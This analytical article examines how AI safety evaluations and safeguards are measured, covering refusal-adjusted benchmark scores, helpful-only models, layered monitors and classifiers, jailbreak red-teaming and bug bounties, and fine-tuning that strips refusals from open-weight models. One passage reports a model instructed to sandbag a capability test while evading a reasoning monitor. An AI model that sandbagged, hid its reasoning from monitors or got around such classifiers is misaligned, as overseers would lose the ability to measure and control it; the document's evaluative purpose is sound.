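OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protections, according to the Turkish news site TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The tested system may therefore have differed from the product in both weights and safeguards. TRT Haber also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in 5 hours 18 minutes for $50, whereas Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The lower figures presumably come from one fast run, so they are less useful for estimating what an attacker should expect to spend.

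### How refusals distort capability scores

A model can still refuse questions when the classifiers are turned off. If it refuses one in a test of dangerous knowledge, an ordinary marking scheme counts the answer as wrong, so the score mixes refusals with gaps in the model's knowledge.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has this problem. Scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then introduced realistic mistakes to produce 156 questions about what had gone wrong. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after OpenAI used probes to identify refusals and counted them all as correct.

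Suppose a test has *N* questions, of which the model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*. There are three obvious ways to calculate the score:

- counting refusals as wrong gives *c / N*
- leaving out the refused questions gives *c / (N − r)*
- counting refusals as right gives *(c + r) / N*

OpenAI publishes scores using the first and last of these methods. SecureBio leaves out refused questions. The table applies all three methods to OpenAI's four tests of whether a model could help a novice with a known biological threat. The scores that leave out refusals are calculated here from OpenAI's two published scores, assuming that refusals earned no marks in the original score.

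| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% |

The marking method changes the outcome of only the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people normally learn through hands-on work or from specialists. Astra's two published scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or cautious partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. Astra scores well below the expert baseline if those 16 responses are marked wrong, and comfortably above it if they are marked right. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra passed three of the four thresholds depends on marking them right.

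Leaving out refused questions assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. But a model may refuse the most dangerous questions, and these could be harder or easier than average. Counting refusals as correct avoids the assumption by taking the worst case, which makes sense for a company deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards.

A model that refused every question would get a pessimistic score of 100%, so a model that scores higher than another may know more or may simply refuse more. OpenAI found that Astra refused more often than previous models on some of these tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

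OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but that term describes only the effect of the refusals OpenAI detected. Elsewhere in the card, the company says its capability tests give a lower bound on what the model could do, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability. The adjustment can also miss replies that hold back useful detail without looking like refusals. Safe completion training makes such replies more likely, and OpenAI counts them as successes too on the tacit knowledge test.

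### Why a helpful-only model is an imperfect answer

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a helpful-only model. OpenAI did this when it tested more advanced biological abilities, because it had trained the release model to refuse many requests in those areas.

The helpful-only version didn't always do better. It scored 0.35 on predicting how small changes to the human protein SHP2 would affect its function, while the release model scored 0.40. It was slightly better at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, scoring 0.45 against 0.42, and somewhat better at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve. Both versions scored zero on a test of protein binding, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. None of these results reached OpenAI's thresholds.

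If the two versions differed only in refusals, the helpful-only model should do at least as well every time, apart from chance. The gap on SHP2 may be chance, but a helpful-only model is also trained differently, which can change its skills as well as its willingness to help. For SHP2, OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its table. That is a sensible way to estimate risk, but a column headed with the model's name may then contain a result from either version.

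Anthropic had similar trouble with its helpful-only variant, which sometimes still refused requests and sometimes underperformed. A low helpful-only score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because leftover refusals or damaged skills can cause it. Comparing it with the release model's score and checking the transcripts for refusals gives a better estimate than either score alone.

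A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbagged in OpenAI's capability tests. But if a model sandbagged without refusing, neither adjusting for refusals nor helpful-only training would reliably correct the score.

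### Reading one table step by step

The Astra card also covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models. OpenAI gave their results on the four novice-level biology tests in a short table with these figures:

| Test | Sol's score | Luna's score | Threshold for High | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 50.6% | 49.1% | 31% | pass@1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 44.4% | 34.9% | 54% | pass@1 |
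| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 79.2% | 69.2% | 80% | cons@32 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.4% | pass@1 |

1. **Check the model.** GPT-6 Sol is a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears throughout the same card as the comparison for Astra. It is easy to copy a number under the wrong name.

2. **Look for the configuration.** The table has no label for it. OpenAI sends readers to the main biology section for a full description of the tests, where it explains that its models' trained refusals can lower their scores. The most likely reading is that these are the trained models and not helpful-only versions. Whether the production classifiers were on is less certain, though a developer trying to measure capability would normally turn them off.

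3. **Read the metric.** "Pass@1" normally means the share of questions that a model gets right in one attempt. "Cons@32" normally means that the tester takes the model's most common answer from 32 attempts. Combining attempts can raise a score, so the 79.2% for tacit knowledge isn't directly comparable with the other figures in the column.

4. **Find out how the developer treated refusals.** OpenAI gave Astra two scores on each test but gives Sol and Luna only one, without saying whether it includes the adjustment. This matters most for Sol's tacit knowledge score, which is 0.8 percentage points below the threshold. One question on that test is worth about 1.7 points, so counting a single refusal as correct could put Sol above it.

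5. **Compare the score with a related model.** Luna's 69.2% on tacit knowledge is higher than Astra's unadjusted 63.33%. It would be surprising if OpenAI's fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model knew more about laboratory work than its flagship. Astra's 16 refusals are a much more plausible explanation, and its adjusted score of 90.00% reverses the order. But if the figures for Sol and Luna are unadjusted, comparing them with Astra's 90.00% would be unfair in the other direction.

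6. **See what the developer decided on the basis of the scores.** OpenAI treats both models as High capability in biology, so Sol's near miss makes no difference to that decision. Luna's scores had another consequence. OpenAI did not put Luna through separate tests for the more severe Critical level because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests in the table.

That decision is reasonable if Luna knows less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but less well supported if Luna only refused more often. OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. That tendency would also lower a biology score that isn't adjusted for refusals. Luna is probably still the weaker model, given its size and price, but a second column counting refusals as correct would have let readers check.

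## Working out how much each layer contributes

A harmful answer reaches the user of a hosted model only if the model complies with the request and every other layer then misses the answer. The basic relation is:

*chance that harm gets through = chance that the model complies × chance that the other layers miss it, given that the model complied*

A monitor's contribution depends on whether it catches the harmful answers that the model's training failed to prevent, but developers usually test monitors on a general collection of harmful conversations.

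OpenAI has published the first of these numbers for GPT-6 Astra. Without a monitor, the trained model had a safe score of 0.998 on biology requests that OpenAI classes as severe. If that score is the share of requests Astra handled safely, the model would give a harmful answer to 2 of every 1,000.

The second number has to be invented, because OpenAI's test of its misuse monitor doesn't show how often the monitor catches Astra's own failures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a monitor misses 10% of harmful answers. For 1,000 severe requests:

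- with both layers, 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.2 harmful answers get through, or one in every 5,000 requests
- without the monitor, 2 get through
- with neither layer, up to 1,000 get through

The last figure is an upper limit because it is calculated as if a model without refusal training would comply with every request. Helpful-only models sometimes refuse, and their answers can be wrong even when they comply.

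The number of harmful answers the monitor stops depends on the model it is used with. It stops 1.8 with Astra and would stop 900 with a model that never refuses. Because it cuts harmful answers tenfold in both cases, ratios compare layers better than counts do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 on the same test, which would mean 57 harmful answers without the monitor and 5.7 with it. A developer could reasonably consider the monitor essential for Sol but a modest extra for Astra.

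### When both layers fail on the same requests

The example assumed that the monitor catches Astra's failures at the same rate as harmful answers in general. The actual rate for Astra's failures may be lower, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 requests are disguised and that both of Astra's failures are among them. If Astra had complied with all 1,000 requests, the monitor would have missed 5 of the 10 answers to disguised requests and 95 of the other 990, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. But its miss rate on the two answers that Astra actually gives is 50%.

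| Layers in place | Harmful answers that get through if failures are independent | Harmful answers that get through if failures are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and monitor | 0.2 | 1 |
| Refusal training only | 2 | 2 |
| Monitor only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Correlation makes the full system five times worse, but testing either layer alone would give the same result in both columns. If the monitor missed every harmful answer that Astra let through, it would add no protection, even though it caught 90% of harmful answers in its own test.

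This is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately, "to decorrelate our safeguards". If the model and the monitor learned from the same examples, any kind of request missing from those examples would be unfamiliar to both.

Training the layers separately can't remove every shared cause of failure. Both layers presumably enforce the same company policy, so a danger that the policy doesn't cover could get past both. The second tier of the monitor is also a language model, and some ways of disguising a request may work on language models generally. OpenAI doesn't publish a figure for how correlated the layers' failures remain.

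That figure would be hard to measure directly. A test of 1,000 severe requests would produce about two failures by Astra. Even if the monitor caught both, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 22%, because a monitor with that rate would catch both about 5% of the time. Collecting 100 failures would take about 50,000 requests. A developer can get failures faster by using jailbreaks or a helpful-only model, but the monitor would then be tested on a different mix of answers.

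### Why a test score is not a rate of harm

These figures are per 1,000 requests in a test, not per 1,000 users or conversations. The severe biology test draws on synthetic prompts, red-teaming and production data, and a different mix would give a different score. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its production benchmarks, which it built from difficult cases, do not represent average traffic.

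Jailbreaks can sharply lower a model's safety score. On the ordinary severe biology test, Astra scored 0.998 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943. When OpenAI tested them with adversarial prompts written by attacker models, Astra refused 98.2% of severe biology attacks and Sol refused 10.3%, so Astra's compliance rate rose from 0.2% to 1.8% and Sol's from 5.7% to about 90%. The comparison puts Sol at a disadvantage because OpenAI aimed the attacks at earlier models, but it shows that a model can look safe on direct requests and have very little resistance to disguised ones.

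Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.998*ⁿ*, or about 18% after 100 attempts. Attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal and a model may keep refusing the same question. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

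Scores for harmless requests need the same care. Astra refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, compared with 1.1% for Sol. If 1 in 10,000 biology questions on a service were severe, a million questions would include 100 severe ones, and Astra would refuse about 22,000 harmless ones at its tested rate. The real number of refusals is probably much lower, because developers tend to fill such tests with harmless questions that sound dangerous, but even a small increase in over-refusal matters to a company with many users.

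SecureBio's results show the problem with combining scores from different tests. OpenAI reports that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, a lower score than the model alone got on OpenAI's own test. Adding classifiers is very unlikely to have made Astra more compliant. More likely, SecureBio chose different requests and used a different standard for what should be refused.

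Astra's replies to the 17.1% of requests it didn't refuse may not all have been dangerous. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the replies it didn't count as refusals varied substantially in risk. SecureBio's comparison of the two models is more informative, because both took the same test. Sol refused 66.2% of the requests marked for refusal and allowed 99% of the benign ones, while Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Astra's system therefore blocked more of the requests marked for refusal, but also nearly five times as many benign ones. The results can't show whether the model or its classifiers caused either change.

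### An experiment that changes one layer

The direct way to measure a classifier's contribution is to send the same attacks to the same model with and without the classifier. Anthropic did this in its 2025 work on constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. Anthropic used a language model to turn the list into many synthetic examples, then trained classifiers on them to screen Claude's inputs and outputs.

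In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusal training therefore stopped only 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers missed about 5% of the answers Claude gave to the rest (4.4 / 86 = 0.051). The 14% is a poor guide to how well refusal training handled ordinary harmful requests, because Anthropic had chosen attack methods known to work against language models.

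The classifiers made Claude refuse about 0.4 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and added nearly 24% to the compute needed to run it. Anthropic's 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, mostly addressed both problems. It evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it, which helps when neither looks harmful by itself. Classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

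Anthropic based Fable 5's cyber safeguards on this line of work. Fable 5 also provides the clearest recent comparison of a model with and without such a layer.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of Fable 5's classifiers and its fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The classifiers fired so consistently across the cyber tests that Anthropic treats Fable 5's performance as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The right-hand column below therefore uses Opus 4.8's scores in place of Fable 5's.

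| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, as a stand-in for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of steps towards an exploit that the model achieved | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known vulnerabilities reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 78.1% |

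The classifiers make a huge difference on the Firefox test and very little on CyberGym. They needn't have worked any less well on CyberGym, because rerouting a request can reduce harm only by as much as the replacement model is weaker. If *f* is the share of attempts that the classifiers reroute, the expected result is:

*(1 − f) × score of the main model + f × score of the replacement*

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. Applying that rate to the Firefox test gives about 9.4% (0.7% of 88.4 plus 99.3% of 8.8). This estimate is rough because it uses a rate from another test and assumes each attempt goes entirely to one model. Opus 4.8 accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary customers, since Opus 4.8 normally has its own cyber safeguards.

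The safeguards took an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, to flag an ExploitBench attempt, and an agent can do a fair amount in that time. However, Anthropic reports in its launch announcement that when Fable 5 was set to block flagged requests instead of rerouting them, the model made no progress on Anthropic's cyber tests. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests, so they don't show how the safeguards handle a careful attacker.

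Anthropic also says that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure mostly describes how often customers notice the safeguards. Most sessions have nothing to do with hacking or biology, so both excellent and poor classifiers could have a low rate. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flagged sessions were harmless. Anthropic admits that some were, and for now it deliberately sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

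The new classifiers seem to contribute almost nothing outside their target areas. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, on harmful requests across 16 areas of its usage policy, without a system prompt. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 did so 96.94% of the time, a difference within the margin of error, so the protection on these topics comes from the shared weights.

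The Mythos comparison can't measure refusal training, because both products have it. One of Anthropic's tests of political influence campaigns comes closer. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5 completed 67.1% of the steps in a simulated voter suppression campaign and 46.8% in a campaign to inflame social divisions. The fully trained versions refused essentially from the first turn. Harmlessness training provided nearly all the protection in this case, and no classifier was needed, although the requests were undisguised.

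Refusal training was less reliable for cyber misuse. When Mythos 5 worked as a coding agent without added safeguards, it refused 90.25% of malicious requests, compared with 95.24% for Opus 4.8. It also completed more of the legitimate security work, 99.64% compared with 94.84%. Fable 5's classifiers make it much more restrictive than Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, even though the model itself refuses slightly fewer malicious requests.

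### How the classifiers held up under attack

Testers tried several attacks on the cyber safeguards, and most failed. Anthropic designed the tasks so that older Claude models could usually complete them, which made a failure more likely to come from the safeguards or the model's own refusals than from a lack of ability.

In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker built on a helpful-only model had up to 400 turns to complete each task. It could rewind the conversation after a block and split a task into innocent-looking pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. This is strong evidence that Fable 5 is harder to misuse, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new classifiers, because Fable 5 also has different weights from the Opus models. Running the same test on Mythos 5 would have come much closer to isolating that effect.

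The public half of the bug bounty, which used Opus 4.8 with similar defences, had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June 2026. Two succeeded, both on simpler tasks, and neither method worked across tasks. The private half, against Fable 5 itself, had received 2,000 submissions with no successes. If those submissions had been independent trials, the success rate would almost certainly be below about 0.15%. But participants couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind after a block, as a real attacker might.

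Two other groups got further. Within a few hours, the UK's AISI found a way to get answers to single harmful cyber questions. After about two more days, its method sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, but not reliably for a whole task. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability despite safeguards like Fable's. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

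These results fit Anthropic's stated expectation that its classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. They also show why a success rate per attempt can be misleading. Someone who finds a reliable method can reuse it, so the time needed to find one may matter more than the number of failed attempts. Once a method is found, protection depends on whether Anthropic notices it and updates the classifiers.

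### Daybreak Blue changes access, but which layer?

OpenAI's comparison of standard access with Daybreak Blue looks similar to the comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5, but it is harder to interpret. Its tasks represent work that security defenders might need to do, so a higher completion rate is good when the user is trustworthy.

| Task | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue |
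|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% | 5% | 90% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% | 8% | 66% |

Both models also completed all the vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching tasks under Daybreak Blue. Astra completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that fall largely outside the programme's purpose, so some limits remain.

OpenAI doesn't isolate the layer responsible for these differences. It relaxes some of the misuse monitor's limits for vetted users but doesn't say whether Daybreak Blue also changes the model's own refusals, for example through different instructions or the adjustable boundary it trained into Astra.

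The published figures fit different contributions from the monitor. If Daybreak Blue changes only the monitor, the standard monitor must stop about 97% of the exploit tasks that Astra would otherwise complete, since 2.4 is 2.6% of 92. If the standard model declines half of those tasks itself, the monitor must stop about 95% of the rest. If the model declines nearly all of them, the monitor may contribute nothing.

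Measuring Astra in its standard setting with the monitor off would settle most of the question. Without that measurement, a reader can use the 2.4% and the 92% to compare what two groups of customers can do, but can't attribute the difference to either refusal training or the monitor.

### What a system prompt can cover

System prompts are easier to study because a developer can run the same test with and without one. Anthropic made this comparison for conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its multi-turn tests, a simulated user talks to the model at length, and the model passes only if it responds appropriately throughout.

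| Model | API, no system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

Fable 5 had the lowest score of the three without a prompt (58%) and the highest with it (96%). The margins of error are wide, at 14 points either way for the 58%, so the exact ranking isn't certain, but the improvement is much too large to be noise. The higher score is more relevant to a family choosing between chatbots, while the lower one is a better starting point for a company building its own support service on the API.

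The average also doesn't show which problems the prompt fixed. Anthropic's reviewers had found that the model followed the contested practice of suggesting substitutes for self-harm and offered diagnoses that users had not mentioned. The updated prompt made both less common. It only partly stopped the model from validating a user's wish to avoid professional help, and it had less effect on replies that treated self-harm as an effective way of coping.

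A prompt can also correct outdated information in the weights. The claude.ai prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but without that prompt the model may still name a discontinued one.

Such gains can come with more refusals of harmless requests. On Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, the claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5's harmless response rate from 96.94% to 98.51%, cutting the share of harmful responses roughly in half. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. That still seems a reasonable tradeoff, since fewer than 1 in 200 harmless requests were refused.

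The same prompt doesn't help every model equally and may sometimes do harm. In long conversations testing child safety, Fable 5 improved from 88% to 96% with the claude.ai prompt, but the older Sonnet 4.6 fell from 92% to 85%. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall.

OpenAI's confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to ask before acting, also works better against some types of mistake than others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant tests, and data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.5%. A model can easily tell when to apply an instruction to ask before spending money, but an agent that doesn't realise it is about to disclose something private has no obvious point at which to ask.

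## Judging a model whose weights are released

People who download an open-weight model get the results of its training but none of the developer's deployment-time safeguards. In the layer calculation above, the chance that the other layers miss a harmful answer is therefore 100% until a new host adds its own layers.

Some companies that host open-weight models add deployment-time safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies adopting these models can combine several detection methods around them, and some developers publish classifiers for this purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. These classifiers protect the customers of a company that installs them, but they don't constrain someone who runs the model privately. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, anyone with access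 to the model can easily disable them.

A developer also can't recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. That model had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues were writing. OpenAI could publish a safer version, but existing copies would still work.

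### Retraining can remove refusals

Refusal training is weak evidence that a released model will remain safe, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs far less data and computing power than building a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, harmful fine-tuning can quickly undo alignment training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. The Forum says this is because current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place.

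In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) retrained the company's own gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An attacker can therefore get a compliant model without losing much of its capability.

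Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so most people who want such a model wouldn't need to retrain one themselves.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models also have this weakness. It cites an experiment in which researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The same approach worked on Llama-2, an open-weight model, so restricting downloads would leave part of the problem unsolved.

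The objection holds for refusal training, which is fragile wherever someone can retrain the model. But a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can screen the customer and the training data, retest the model afterwards and keep its classifiers running. It can also close the service. The company can do none of this once someone else has a copy of the weights.

Refusal rates still matter to people who use the downloaded model as it is. A company building a homework helper, for instance, does not want to remove refusals and would like to know how often the model fails to refuse. It should test again after any customising, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

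### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A refusal rate can't establish an upper limit on misuse, so a developer needs to find out what a tampered version of the model could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of open-weight models requires this. OpenAI assessed a tampered version of gpt-oss-120b before release, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so.

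Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. This goes further than testing a helpful-only model, which no longer refuses but has gained no new skills.

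The threshold was "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. In biology, they used a helpful-only version.

Retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline. Testing only the release model would have missed this ability. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. It scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge but below o3 on the rest of OpenAI's biology benchmarks. On four further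 tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average.

In cybersecurity, retraining barely improved the model's performance. The original model never refused in these tests, so the attacker gained nothing by removing refusals. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

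According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that, on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It had not retrained those other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

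### What the gpt-oss test could miss

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their specialist training sets were fairly small, and the cyber set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by splitting work among several agents. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training.

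Outside researchers have raised more general problems with this kind of test, which apply even if OpenAI carried out its own test well. Casper and colleagues note that results depend heavily on how testers set up the attack, and that most studies try only fine-tuning. People can also weaken safeguards by merging a model with another one, deleting parts of it or compressing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the real-world effectiveness of safeguards on open-weight models as a key evidence gap, and mentions gpt-oss as an example of their use.

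OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so it had a stake in the result. Its work with SecureBio is some protection against bias, but OpenAI chose the attack and made the final decision. However, it used its own advanced training methods, which most attackers don't have. The result seems to be good evidence that retraining alone would not have taken gpt-oss far past o3 in 2025. It is weaker evidence about what people could do with the same weights and better tools years later.

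The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. If every developer shows that its release adds only a little to what people can already download, those small additions could together bring open models to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. OpenAI already treats its cheapest GPT-6 model, the hosted Luna, as High in biology.

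### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If an attacker can remove refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on an ordinary dataset and others on a filtered one.

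The filter first used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats, then used a small classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and a little over 9% in the final one.

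The researchers measured "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology facts related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models had much less of this knowledge, and they did no better than chance on questions that didn't show a choice of answers. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of weight updates on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Their resistance was over ten times better than that of the post-training safeguards used for comparison.

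The comparison safeguard, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when a harmful subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' biothreat scores. Many people fine-tune downloaded models for innocent reasons, so a safeguard like circuit breaking can fail by accident as well as under attack.

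In computing terms, 10,000 steps give little protection. O'Brien and colleagues ran each attack in about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and they accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The public dataset and tests behind their experiment cost over $200,000 to build, and assembling dangerous material would take more expertise. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be a serious obstacle. Nobody has measured this properly, so the 10,000 steps are more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting what an attack would cost.

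A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 1,000 questions that could be answered from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the supplied text, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two methods withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

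This limit is less damaging than it might seem, because someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. The model therefore adds less than if it supplied the knowledge itself. But a model with search tools may find the paper on its own. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without background knowledge might also search badly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

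The study has other limits. The models were small, were trained on far less text than a commercial model, and had no training as chat assistants. The tests covered factual questions, not laboratory work. Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for shaping behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to push into misbehaving.

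Results at a larger scale are less encouraging. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such halving. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected for its general ability. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from. But it does mean that a developer's claim to have filtered the training data is nearly worthless unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model no longer knows.

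### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, and a mistake can mean retraining the model from scratch. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a finished model hard to tamper with. One approach is unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge after training.

Methods for making safeguards resist harmful fine-tuning have worked poorly so far. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguard, the best held for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Independent tests deserve much more weight than a developer's own, since a developer who tries only the attacks it trained against will get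 a good result.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and that as few as ten unrelated training examples have been enough to break leading methods. Some newer work aims for mathematical guarantees about what a model can be made to do, but nobody has yet demonstrated these at the scale of a frontier model. The title of an October paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), suggests that even removing the knowledge does not guarantee that a model will resist tampering.

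### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its host

Developers rarely publish results for both the hosted service and the weights alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on an open-weight reasoning model that it also runs as a service.

The service's extra protection, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system, operates outside R1's weights. It compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If there is a match, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, checks the exchange against written safety standards, and the service can withdraw the answer.

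For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. It then combined questions from this set with jailbreak instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek also tested V3 as one of the main models.

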